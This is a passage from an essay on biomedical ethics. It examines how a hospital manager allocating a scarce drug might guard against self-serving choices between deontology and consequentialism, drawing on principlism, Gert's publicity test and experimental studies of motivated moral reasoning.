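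Specifying a principle means adding detail until the conflict disappears, a method Beauchamp takes from the philosopher Henry Richardson. For example, a doctor who also does research owes her patients the best care and owes future patients new knowledge. A hospital could specify that doctors may not do research on their own patients. If that rule blocked valuable studies, the hospital could allow such research as long as the doctor tells the patients about both roles and any conflict between them. The manager's hospital might specify "keep your promises" as "keep promises of scarce drugs unless more than ten other lives depend on them".

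But it might equally specify "more than two". Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, requires a specification to keep the moral commitments of the original principle and wants it to fit well with the other principles people accept. Both versions of the manager's rule could meet these conditions. Annoni objects that without a test of impartiality, two people can follow the method correctly, reach opposite conclusions and each claim to have specified the principle properly. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying and balancing both require a theory of what is good and bad for people. If so, step 3 of the dilemma also applies to principlism.

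A piecewise approach with a definite selection rule avoids part of this criticism, because the rule determines which theory to use when theories conflict. This holds only if the manager didn't choose the rule to suit the case.

### Safeguards

She could fix the rule before she knows which cases will come up. Suppose she faces ten decisions with different values of *n*, and deontology and consequentialism disagree about every one. If she can choose a theory afresh each time, she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of verdicts. If she has to follow deontology up to some threshold number of patients and consequentialism above it, she has only 11, and once she fixes the threshold she has one. But if she may start with either theory and switch up to three times as *n* rises, she has 260, so a rule with many exceptions protects much less against self-serving choices.

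Uhlmann and colleagues didn't test rules that people had fixed in advance. Study 2 offers some indirect support, because participants kept almost exactly to the position they had just taken, with a correlation of 0.98 between their answers to the two versions. But they answered within a single session and had nothing to gain by switching. A manager who has a year to think and a friend on the ward could find a reason why her rule doesn't cover this case.

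A public rule should make self-serving choices harder. Gert's test relies on this by having people consider what would happen if everyone knew that such conduct was allowed. As Annoni describes the test, the conduct is strongly justified if all impartial people would want it publicly allowed, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they disagree. A manager who wants to break her promise because the first patient is rude to the nurses will probably not want to publish that exception as hospital policy.

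Publicity doesn't make a rule impartial, though. Gert's own list of relevant features includes whether someone breaks a moral rule intentionally or only knowingly, and many consequentialists think that makes no difference. The people who write a public rule may also share an interest. Annoni complains that doctors mainly drafted and approved the World Medical Association's international code of ethics. Magelssen, Pedersen and Førde warn in *Sources of bias in clinical ethics case deliberation* that several kinds of bias can affect hospital ethics committees too, so giving the decision to a committee doesn't fully solve the problem. The case for publicity is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than on the experiments.

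The manager can also test her choice on a mirror-image case, in which only the people change places. If she wants to keep her promise to a patient who donates to the hospital, she can ask whether she would keep it to a homeless man while five donors waited. Study 2 bears most directly on this safeguard, and its results are mixed. Of the 38 participants, 24 gave identical ratings to both versions, and all 38 said that race shouldn't count. But liberals who read about Tyrone first scored 0.45 standard deviations below the average on consequentialism, and then 0.51 below it for Chip. Those who read about Chip first scored 0.19 above the average for both. People carried whatever bias they had in the first case over to the second, so the test made their answers consistent but didn't remove the bias.

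A hospital could improve on this by giving each version to different colleagues who don't know about the other one. If those who read about the donor mostly choose deontology and those who read about the homeless man mostly choose consequentialism, the patient's status is probably affecting the choice. Two colleagues wouldn't be enough, because they might disagree for unrelated reasons. Study 1a used 88 students to detect the effect.

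As a safeguard, Childress puts the burden of proof on anyone who departs from a principle. According to Mallia, he and Beauchamp at one stage also listed conditions for letting one principle override another. The manager might have to show that dividing the drug would save the five, and that no other hospital could supply more. This should help with the clever calculations that worried Kulveit, and it is better than asking only whether she has a reason, since people are good at finding reasons. But none of the five studies tests this safeguard, and it helps only if she is tempted to break her word. If the first patient is her friend, she is tempted to use the duty as an excuse for favoring him. She should then also have to justify keeping her promise, with a reason she would accept if he were a stranger and her friend were one of the five.
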